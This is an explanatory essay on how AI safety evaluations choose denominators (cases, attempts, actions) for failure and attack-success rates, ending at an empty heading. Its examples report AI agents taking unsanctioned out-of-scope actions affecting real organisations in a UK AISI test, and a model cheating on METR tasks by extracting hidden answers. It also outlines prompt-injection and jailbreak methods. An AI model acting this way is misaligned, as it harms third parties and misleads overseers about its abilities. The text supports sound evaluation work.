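# Reporting the denominators behind safety rates in AI evaluations

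## What a safety rate counts, and out of what

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test items and records how often the system does something the evaluators count as harmful. Evaluators usually report the result as a percentage, the safety rate, which is the number of failures divided by a number of items. The denominator, or base, is the number of items among which the evaluators counted failures. One test can supply several denominators, and each gives a different rate.

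A test from July 2026 shows how far apart those rates can be. Anthropic reported it in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the model. The test covered prompt injection, an attack on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line). The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in all. With the model's extended thinking switched on, the attack succeeded in 0.56% of attempts (about 45) and in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Anthropic also ran the test with "probes", a safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the attack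 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and in 4 of the 40 scenarios (10%).

All four percentages are correct and describe the same model, attacker and set of scenarios, yet the largest is about 180 times the smallest. The two kinds of rate can also move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, another model in the same table, a smaller share of attempts succeeded with the probes on than with them off (0.41% against 0.45%), but more scenarios had at least one success (11 against 8).

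News coverage tends to lead with one number. The same card has a browser test with 129 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with an attack success rate of zero percent across those scenarios, and added that the claim concerned Anthropic's own software. That result came from the configuration with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, and with thinking on, the attacker succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. That spring, VentureBeat had led with 31.5% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards. The attacker succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, about twice that share.

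### Cases, attempts and events

Evaluators use many words for what they count, and "test" can mean almost any of them. A *case* is one item in the evaluation, such as a task paired with an attack. Anthropic's scenarios are cases. An *attempt*, or run, is one execution of the system on a case, and a case may have several. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes 122 coding prompts, half malicious and half legitimate, with 10 runs of each, "for a total of 1,220 tests". By these definitions, those "tests" are attempts on 122 cases.

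An *event* is one action or response within an attempt. An agent that opens a file, runs a command and sends a message has produced three events, and a long task can contain dozens.

A *safety check* is a classifier, filter or reviewer that can stop an event before it takes effect. Auto mode combines the probes, which check incoming data, with a classifier that checks outgoing actions and blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. If a report gave one rate for each layer, the two rates would therefore have different denominators.

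The *failure rule* is the written condition under which a case counts as a safety failure. Applying it to a case produces a *verdict* of pass or fail. The failure rate can depend heavily on whether the rule counts what the agent tries to do or only what it gets done. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 cases in which the attack reaches the agent through a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and images. Its rule counts an attack as successful once the agent submits the dangerous operation, even if something then blocks it. If a safety check blocked every dangerous operation, the agent could still fail every case without doing any damage.

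### Attack success rate

The most common safety rate for agents is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of cases or attempts in which an attack met its goal. A report has to state whether the denominator is cases or attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring deliberate attacks on AI systems, calls the name misleading because it suggests a count of attacks, while the rate reflects how many attack goals were met. According to the chapter, an ASR has a definite meaning only once the evaluators have fixed the success criterion, the distribution of harmful goals they sample from, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

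Evaluators also have to say how many attempts make up one count. Sampling many responses per prompt and counting a success if any is harmful estimates a different quantity from sampling one, and that quantity is always equal or higher. On a benchmark of 1,130 selected attacks, the Opus 5 card reports a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts.

Benchmarks from 2026 use different denominators for the attack success rate (ASR). *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) divides by payloads, the pieces of hostile input, and applies a separate success threshold to each of three attack goals. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports one ASR over all evaluated cases and another over only those in which the agent also completed its ordinary task. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), a study of a defence, calculates the interception rate out of 750 attacks that had all succeeded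 in a baseline run, but calculates the ASR after the defence out of all evaluable cases in a category. These choices are reasonable for the questions they answer, but an ASR of 20% under one of them isn't comparable to an ASR of 20% under another.

### From planned cases to executed actions

Denominators usually shrink between the test plan and the results table. For cases the chain runs from planned to evaluable to comparable.

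*Planned cases* are the ones that the evaluators set out to run, and *evaluable cases* are the ones that produced a verdict. A planned case that produced no verdict, for instance because the server rejected the request, is *inconclusive*. An evaluation that does not separate planned from evaluable cases can give a broken run a perfect score. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes four runs of ASB, a security benchmark for agents, in which all 400 requests were rejected. ASB has only two verdicts and scores any run that breaks as a failed attack, so each of the four runs received an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. That figure is 0/400, with planned cases as the denominator. The accurate result uses evaluable cases and is 0/0, which means there is no rate to report.

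Harder to place are the cases in which the agent ran properly but never met the attack. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, takes them out, on the ground that an agent too weak to reach the planted content has not shown itself to be safe. With N_total for all tasks, N_rf for those capability failures and N_att for the tasks in which the agent took a critical step towards the harm, its definitions are:

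N_sc = N_total − N_rf  
ASR = N_att / N_sc

*MobileWorldSafety* calls N_sc the number of scorable tasks. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) does the opposite in a similar situation. It keeps an evaluated attempt in the denominator as an unsuccessful attack even if the agent never selects the skills in question, and excludes only jobs that were launched but not evaluated. Anthropic avoided the problem in its browser test by choosing environments in which the agent always views the attack.

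*Comparable cases* are those on which every system compared produced a verdict under the same conditions and the same failure rule. They matter whenever a report compares two systems, or one system with and without a defence. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* gives an example using Mistral-Nemo-12B. ASB's scoring gave an ASR of 30.0% with a certain defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to do nothing. But in each run with the defence, 64 to 71 of the 400 cases ended in a rejected request, compared with 4 without it. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs (two with the defence and two without), the ASR was 35.6% with the defence and 30.3% without it.

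Keeping the conditions the same is also difficult. Anthropic's July and September cards both give Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on a set of 61 malicious coding prompts, run 10 times each, but the July card reports 89.00% and the September card 83.6%. The September card attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation. Comparing one model's July rate with another's September rate would therefore also compare two versions of the evaluation.

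An event begins when the agent *proposes* an action. A safety check may then *evaluate*, or judge, the action. The action is then either *blocked* or *executed*. A check may cover only some of an agent's actions, and any action that no check evaluates is executed. Executed events are therefore all proposed events minus the blocked ones. Subtracting blocked events from evaluated events counts only the events that the check judged and allowed.

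### The counts for System A

An invented evaluation shows both chains. System A is an agent with one safety check. Its evaluators plan 500 cases, each pairing a task with an attack, and run each case once, so the number of attempts equals the number of cases. All the events come from the 460 evaluable cases.

| Unit | Population | All | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Planned | 500 | – |
| Cases | Inconclusive | 40 | – |
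| Cases | Evaluable | 460 | 41 with at least one harmful proposed action; 18 with a harmful executed action |
| Events | Proposed | 6,900 | 69 |
| Events | Evaluated | 4,600 | 55 |
| Events | Blocked | 230 | 46 |
| Events | Executed | 6,670 | 23 |

Of the 6,900 proposed actions, the safety check judged 4,600 and did not judge the other 2,300. It blocked 230 of the actions it judged and allowed 4,370. The 4,370 allowed actions and the 2,300 unjudged ones make up the 6,670 executed actions. In the harmful column, 9 allowed actions and 14 unjudged ones make up the 23 executed. There is no row for comparable cases because there is no second system yet.

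Suppose that the failure rule says a case fails when the agent executes a harmful action. System A then failed in 18 of its 460 evaluable cases:

18 / 460 = 3.9%

An evaluator who counts actions would divide the harmful executed actions by all executed actions:

23 / 6,670 = 0.34%

The first rate is about eleven times the second because each case contains many actions, nearly all of them harmless. A developer could report a failure rate of 0.34% and a critic could report 3.9%, and both would have counted correctly. A reader who has only the percentage cannot tell which rate it is, and would need the counts to convert one into the other.

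### Who relies on these rates

Developers use safety rates to decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports test results alongside the safeguards the company chose. For cyber misuse, these include a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate. In making that decision, the company weighs two rates with different denominators, one counting harmful requests and the other harmless ones. Developers also use test results to assess models against formal thresholds. The Mythos 5.1 card classifies the model as "inconclusive" on a threshold for harmful manipulation, partly because the model scored near the ceiling of the test. "Inconclusive" here describes a judgement about the whole model, not test cases that failed to run.

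Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with Gray Swan, Anthropic and other developers on the benchmark behind the 0.2% and 2.0% figures above. In Anthropic's cards, it replaced an older benchmark that no longer distinguished between Claude models, which had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Benchmark developers regularly have to decide whether to replace a test for this reason, and they also use ASRs to rank models and to argue that a defence works. Policymakers have to interpret the results before they act on them, according to an explainer on safety evaluations from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET warns that many of the available metrics are proxies for the risk in question, a limitation that remains whichever denominator is used.

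Buyers perhaps have the hardest job, because they must compare vendors who count differently. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 31.5% with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, and concluded that the two figures were not on the same scale. Anthropic's figure is a share of attempts by an attacker that adapts to the model, across 129 browser environments. OpenAI's covers attacks it already knew, against connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat advises security teams to ask each vendor for an ASR with and without safeguards for every kind of environment in which they will use the agent, and to get in writing which figure applies to their own integration. It also advises them to run their own injection test with a set pass threshold. That threshold needs a unit, because on Anthropic's coding test without probes, Opus 5 would pass a 1% limit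 counted by attempts (0.56%) but fail it counted by scenarios (32.5%).

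## Choosing the unit: cases, attempts or events

The right unit depends on what someone wants to predict. The attempt rate estimates how often a single try goes wrong, which matters most when an attacker gets one chance. The case rate, which counts a case as failed if any of its attempts failed, estimates the share of situations a persistent attacker can make go wrong. The event rate measures harm per action, which suits a team that knows roughly how many actions its agents will take in a month and wants to estimate how many will be harmful.

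Converting one of these rates into another requires further information. The per-attempt and per-case rates are the easiest to convert, because a short formula connects them under two assumptions.

### At least one success in k attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt on a case succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other outcome the attack succeeds at least once:

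P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, this gives 9.6% at 10 attempts, 60% at 90 and 98% at 392. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

The figure of 392 comes from a dispute over two jailbreak methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues. They reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Generation Exploitation varies the settings under which the model produces text. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With GCG, they spent 500 steps optimising a string to add to the prompt, then generated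 a single response.

A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time would almost certainly count as a success in a best-of-392 test and almost certainly as a failure in a test with one response. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore reject the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 as evidence that one method is more effective. They suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, drawn from the strings it produced along the way. They object only to the original comparison, not to the method, so Generation Exploitation might still come out ahead. Matching the number of responses would not make the comparison entirely fair, however. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two attacks can generate the same number of responses but need very different amounts of computation.

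Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition works without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified prompts from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a high 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for one response per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't exactly comparable. Some of the "harmful" prompts were also innocuous (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), which raises all these rates. Even so, 50 repetitions of the unmodified prompt are an obvious baseline for any jailbreak that gets 50 tries.

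Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response to each of 50 unmodified requests, their model-based judge found no successes against Llama 2 7B Chat. With 100 responses to each, it found at least one success for half the requests. Some of that rise may come from the judge's mistakes, since it scores 100 responses per request instead of one.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a story by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut its parallel searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

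Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so readers can infer little about current systems from their success rates. The arithmetic still applies to any model that samples its answers.

### When some cases are harder than others

The formula describes one case. Applying it to a whole evaluation by using the average attempt rate assumes that every case is equally easy to attack, which is rarely true.

Suppose an evaluation makes ten attempts at each of ten cases, and the average failure rate per attempt is 10%. If every case has an independent 10% chance of failing at each attempt, the expected share of cases that fail at least once is about 65%. If one case fails every time and the other nine never do, the failure rate is 10% for both attempts and cases. For a given average attempt rate, the expected case rate is highest when all cases are equally likely to fail. Any unevenness lowers it, because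 repeated failures on the same case add to the count of failed attempts but not to the count of failed cases.

Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 shows how large the error can be. Without probes, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in 67% of scenarios, or about 27 of the 40, but the actual number was 13. The successes were evidently concentrated in a minority of scenarios, perhaps because those were easier, or because an adaptive attacker can build on what has just worked.

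A change in the system can also alter the case rate while the attempt rate barely changes. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, the share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. An evaluator who reported only the attempt rate would have concluded that temperature had little effect.

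System A, the invented agent from the previous section, has only one attempt per case, so its attempt rate and case rate are both 18 / 460 = 3.9%. That figure doesn't show how many cases would fail at least once if an attacker tried each one ten times. The case rate would stay at 3.9% if only the same 18 cases ever failed, but would rise to about 33% if every case carried a 3.9% risk at each attempt. System A's evaluators would have to repeat attempts on the same cases to find out where between those figures it lies.

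### 42 successes across 72 scenarios

Readers often have a published attempt rate but no case rate. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, includes a prompt-injection test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. The attack success rate (ASR) against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode was 5.83%.

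The denominator is 72 × 10 = 720 attempts, and 5.83% of 720 is 42. No other whole number of successes rounds to that percentage. The announcement does not give the number of scenarios in which those 42 successes occurred, but the design sets limits. One scenario can hold at most 10 successes, so 42 successes need at least 5 scenarios. At the other extreme, each success could belong to a different scenario:

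| Arrangement of the 42 successes | Scenarios with a success | Case rate |
|---|---|---|
| As concentrated as possible | 5 of 72 | 6.9% |
| Equal risk in every scenario (expected value) | 32 or 33 of 72 | about 45% |
| As spread out as possible | 42 of 72 | 58.3% |

If each of n cases is attempted k times and s attempts succeed in total, the number of cases with at least one success is at least s / k, rounded up, and at most the smaller of s and n.

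A developer would need to respond differently to the top and bottom rows. Five scenarios that fail nearly every time suggest a few specific weaknesses that the developer could find and fix. Forty-two scenarios that each fail once suggest a low but widespread risk, and more attempts would probably reveal more failures.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between modes. In Codex's Full Access mode, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded (an ASR of 19.03%), and those successes could have come from as few as 14 scenarios. Auto-review had less than a third as many successful attempts, but the published percentages don't rule out that it failed in more scenarios. That is unlikely, but a count of failing scenarios for each mode would have settled the question.

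The choice of unit doesn't change the percentage when no attempt succeeds. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, so the rate is zero whether it is counted by attempt or by scenario. The unit still affects the confidence interval, because ten attempts on one scenario provide less information than one attempt on each of ten scenarios.

All these figures come from a particular setup. Trajectory Labs used its own browser integration with both agents and did not test the safeguards built into either company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

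### 19 actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published counts of both attempts and events after one of its cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. Agents with internet access, working on a simulated network, took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models.

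By runs, the rate is 10 / 122 = 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, not a share of runs, because one run can contain several actions. A true event rate would require the total number of actions the agents took. The nearest available figure is a count of messages. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security vendor NSFOCUS, reports over 212,000 messages across the 122 runs. With messages as the denominator, the rate is about one unsanctioned action per 11,000 messages, or 0.009%. This rate is rough because a single action can take many messages.

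Many readers wanted a rate for each model. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that 17 of the actions came from runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can work out from those numbers that nine Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, but not how many Mythos 5 runs there were in total. If AISI had done 90 runs of Mythos 5 and five of GPT-5.6 Sol, the shares of runs with an unsanctioned action would have been 10% and 20%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the higher rate despite taking far fewer such actions.

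AISI does give the runs for both models, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine of 43 for Mythos 5.

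A denominator for each model doesn't by itself make the rates comparable. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) called 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", saying that AISI had not established matching test conditions. The rates can be calculated from the run totals, but the objection about conditions still applies. The test covered two simulated networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt made it appear to the agent that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope.

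The run is a better unit here than the action, because counting actions gives a great deal of weight to one run. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most of them came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Even the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so putting 20.9% into the formula would not reliably predict what ten more runs would do.

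### Users and messages

Outside a test there are no planned cases, but there is still a choice of unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. A user here resembles a case and a message resembles an event. Someone who sends one such message among a hundred ordinary ones counts fully towards the share of users, but the ordinary messages enlarge the denominator for messages and lower that share.

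The two suicide figures differ in their rule as well as their unit. The figure for messages includes implicit signs, and the figure for users covers only explicit ones. Under the narrower rule the share of messages would presumably be lower still, so the threefold gap probably understates the effect of the unit. For two other categories, OpenAI describes the signs in the same words for both units:

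| Signs in ChatGPT traffic | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The gaps are about sevenfold and fivefold, but rounding makes ratios between such small figures imprecise. The unrounded ratio of 0.07% to 0.01% could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

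Someone planning support for people in distress needs the share of users. The share of messages is more useful for estimating how many messages a monitoring system would flag, but it can miss some of the risk. OpenAI has also noted that warning signs can be spread across several messages, so a classifier that reads one message at a time may not detect them. This is a reason to count whole conversations too.

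These percentages measure what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied, so none of them is a failure rate. OpenAI reports that 91% of replies complied with its desired behaviour on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 0.15% of users would therefore not give the share of users who received a bad answer.

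### How long attempts dominate an event rate

An event rate gives every action the same weight, so an attempt with 50 actions counts ten times as much as one with 5. If case i contains n_i events, of which h_i are harmful, and there are N cases, the two averages are:

Average over events = (h_1 + … + h_N) / (n_1 + … + n_N)  
Average over cases = (h_1/n_1 + … + h_N/n_N) / N

They agree when all cases have the same length or when harm is equally frequent in short and long cases, but otherwise they differ. Suppose System A's 460 evaluable cases consist of 360 short ones with 5 proposed actions each and 100 long ones with 51 each, for a total of 1,800 + 5,100 = 6,900 proposed actions, as before. Suppose also that 9 of the 69 harmful proposals came in short cases and 60 in long ones.

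| | Cases | Proposed actions | Harmful proposals | Rate per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 360 | 1,800 | 9 | 0.50% |
| Long | 100 | 5,100 | 60 | 1.18% |
| Average over events | 460 | 6,900 | 69 | 1.00% |
| Average over cases | 460 | – | – | 0.65% |

The long cases are 22% of all cases but account for 74% of the actions, so the average over events is weighted towards their rate. The share of cases with at least one harmful proposal is 41 / 460 = 8.9%, which is a different measure from either average.

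Harm may well depend on length in practice. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. People also tire, as in an experiment that Anthropic describes in its auto mode announcement. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one dangerous command among the permission prompts they had to approve or reject. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall catch rate of 13.6% therefore depends on how many testers met the command early.

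Long attempts can also make a system look safer than it is. If System A took twice as many actions to do the same tasks and all the extra actions were harmless, its rate of harmful executed actions would fall from 0.34% (23 / 6,670) to 0.17% (23 / 13,340), even though it did the same harm in the same 18 cases. Anyone comparing event rates between agents should therefore ask for the number of actions per case.

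Evaluators should report the event rate and the case rate together whenever attempts vary much in length. The case rate should come first if a single action does most of the damage, as when an agent deletes a production database. The count of events matters more if the damage adds up with each action, as when each message exposes another customer's record.

When an attacker can retry, the pair to report is the attempt rate and the case rate, along with k. Better still is the number of successes for each case, because readers can then work out the rate for a smaller number of attempts. If s of a case's m attempts succeeded, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is:

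1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. A case with 3 successes in 10 attempts gives 1 − 21/252, or 92%, for five attempts. Averaging this over all cases estimates the case rate at five attempts without assuming that the cases are equally difficult. The estimate does assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it would be misleading for an attacker that learns from earlier attempts. For such an attacker, evaluators can record the attempt at which each case first failed.

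## Writing the pass and failure rule

Two teams can choose the same unit, run the same cases and still report very different rates, because they disagree about what counts as a failure. A complete failure rule states:

- which behaviour counts as harmful, in enough detail that two readers would sort the same examples the same way
- whether the agent fails by trying, or only by succeeding
- the threshold, if the judge gives a graded score
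- how several attempts on a case combine into one verdict
- who or what judges: people, a program or a language model
- what verdict a case gets if it neither passes nor fails

A precise rule can still fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Judges would agree on every verdict, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Vagueness is a more common fault. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies seldom define success beyond the broad idea of complying with a harmful prompt. If the harm is contested, as stereotyping is, the judge then has to supply the definition.

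*MMSkillRisk*, the benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's skill packages, has an unusually detailed rule. Before any run, its developers specified each case's attack target, the operation that must occur and the evidence that would prove it. Any other dangerous action by the agent does not count as a success, even if the attack prompted it. Each case is judged a success, a failure, unverified or not applicable. "Unverified" covers runs that broke off or left an incomplete record without showing the dangerous operation. Those cases count in the denominator of 108 but not in the numerator, so the benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) is a minimum.

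### Attempted and completed harm

An agent can commit to a harmful instruction, submit the action to a tool, have the tool execute it, and see it take effect. A rule can set the threshold for failure at any of these stages. *MMSkillRisk* sets it at submission, so a dangerous request counts as a failure even if the program is missing or the server is unreachable. A plan doesn't count, and neither does a command the agent only quotes.

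Changing the failure rule can change the reported rate. The benchmark has a second measure that also counts explicit commitments the agent has not yet acted on. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed the attacker in 99 of the 108 cases (91.7%), compared with 88 (81.5%) under the submission rule. The second measure also requires evidence that the instruction came from an image, so the difference of 11 cases is net of any that this requirement excluded. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, both measures gave 12.0%.

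A rule that counts submitting an operation as a success also hides how many attempts took effect. *MMSkillRisk* lists both the share of cases with an attempt and the share with a success for seven of its nine combinations of model and agent software. The two shares are identical in all seven, as expected under this rule.

System A's agent proposed a harmful action in 41 of its 460 evaluable cases (8.9%) and executed a harmful action in 18 of the 460 (3.9%).

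In the remaining 23 cases with a harmful proposal, the safety check blocked every harmful action. (System A also executed 23 harmful actions in all, but the match is a coincidence.)

The 8.9% supports the claim that the agent tries to do something harmful in about one in eleven cases on these tasks and under these attacks. This is the better figure for comparing two versions of the underlying model, or for a customer who will run the agent behind a different safety check. The 3.9% supports a claim about the agent and its check together. A better check would lower this figure without any change in the agent, and people who switch the check off can't rely on it.

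If a developer publishes only the 3.9%, readers can't tell whether the agent rarely attempts harm or attempts it often and gets caught. The second situation is more fragile because safety then depends entirely on the check. Neither the attempt rate nor the execution rate measures damage, since an executed action may achieve nothing, for instance if it sends data to an address that doesn't exist.

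### When any intervention counts as a pass

Some rules make passing much easier. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety check that reads each action an agent proposes and estimates the risk of that action and of what may follow. The paper's main measure, the Safety Rate, is the share of unsafe attempts in which the check intervenes at least once before the attempt ends. For checks that only label actions, an "unsafe" label counts as an intervention.

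Under this rule, the timing of the intervention doesn't matter. Suppose an agent emails a customer database to a stranger at step 4, and the check blocks a different email at step 9. The attempt counts as a pass even though the agent had already leaked the database.

System A's Safety Rate would have the 41 cases with a harmful proposal as its denominator. The check intervened in at least 23 of them, where it blocked every harmful action, and it may also have blocked something in the other 18. The Safety Rate could therefore be anything from 56% (23 / 41) to 100% (41 / 41), but either way System A would have executed a harmful action in 44% of the cases (18 / 41).

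Lin and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind don't capture timing, and they add one that does: the share of unsafe attempts in which the first intervention came strictly before the first hazardous step. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leakage, unauthorised access and similar risks, the two measures put three safety checks in opposite orders:

| Safety check | Intervened at any point (Safety Rate) | Intervened before the first hazardous step |
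|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 6.0% |
| DreamGuard | 77.2% | 34.8% |
| TRACES | 72.8% | 48.4% |

The right-hand column is too strict because it leaves out blocks at the hazardous step itself. Those blocks are still in time, since these checks see an action before the agent executes it. The table therefore doesn't show whether PolicyGuard stopped most of the harm at that step or reacted too late. Readers need the share of attempts with a first intervention at or before the hazardous step. For DreamGuard, that share lies roughly between 34.8% and 77.2%. The range is approximate because the timing measure leaves out attempts in which nobody could reliably locate the hazardous step. People also disagree about where the step is. Two annotators independently chose the same one in 79.6% of the ASSE-Security attempts, and a difference of one step is enough to change an intervention from early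 to merely on time.

A check can achieve a high Safety Rate and a high share of early interventions by interrupting nearly everything. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of DreamGuard's training, its Safety Rate on ASSE-Security rose to 100% and its share of early interventions rose to 63.0%, but it also interrupted 92.0% of the harmless attempts.

Two other numbers in the paper don't fit their written definitions. The first is the average number of steps by which early interventions preceded the hazard. The formula averages only attempts with an early intervention, so the result cannot be less than one step. The reported value for DreamGuard on ASSE-Security is 0.61, which suggests that the average also includes attempts with no early intervention. The second is the Safety Rate for an agent with no safety check in a live test of 48 unsafe cases. It was 18.75% (9 cases), compared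 with 72.92% (35 cases) with DreamGuard. An agent without a check has no interventions, so by the definition its rate should be zero. The live test must have used a different rule under the same name, presumably one that also passes an agent that does no harm without intervention.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

The widest gap of this kind in 2026 comes from a measure of capability. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", all from the same runs. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs for each. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model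 with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result then depended on what to do with those runs:

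| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. If it could have, the estimate of its ability is too low. Counting the run as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the resulting time horizon as nearly seven full-time working weeks, a figure that would mislead anyone who wants the work done.

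Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in comparable runs where it didn't cheat. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which explains why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on how well METR detects cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every treatment. The prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. And the test suite has few tasks of the lengths in question; according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more.

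Even the ranking of models depends on how cheating is scored. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below that if cheating counts as failure and above it otherwise, although the interval of 5 to 40 hours leaves even the first comparison unsettled.

Counting cheating as failure is strict when the claim is that a model is useful, but lenient when the claim is that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. METR made the second kind of claim when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

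### Errors by the judge

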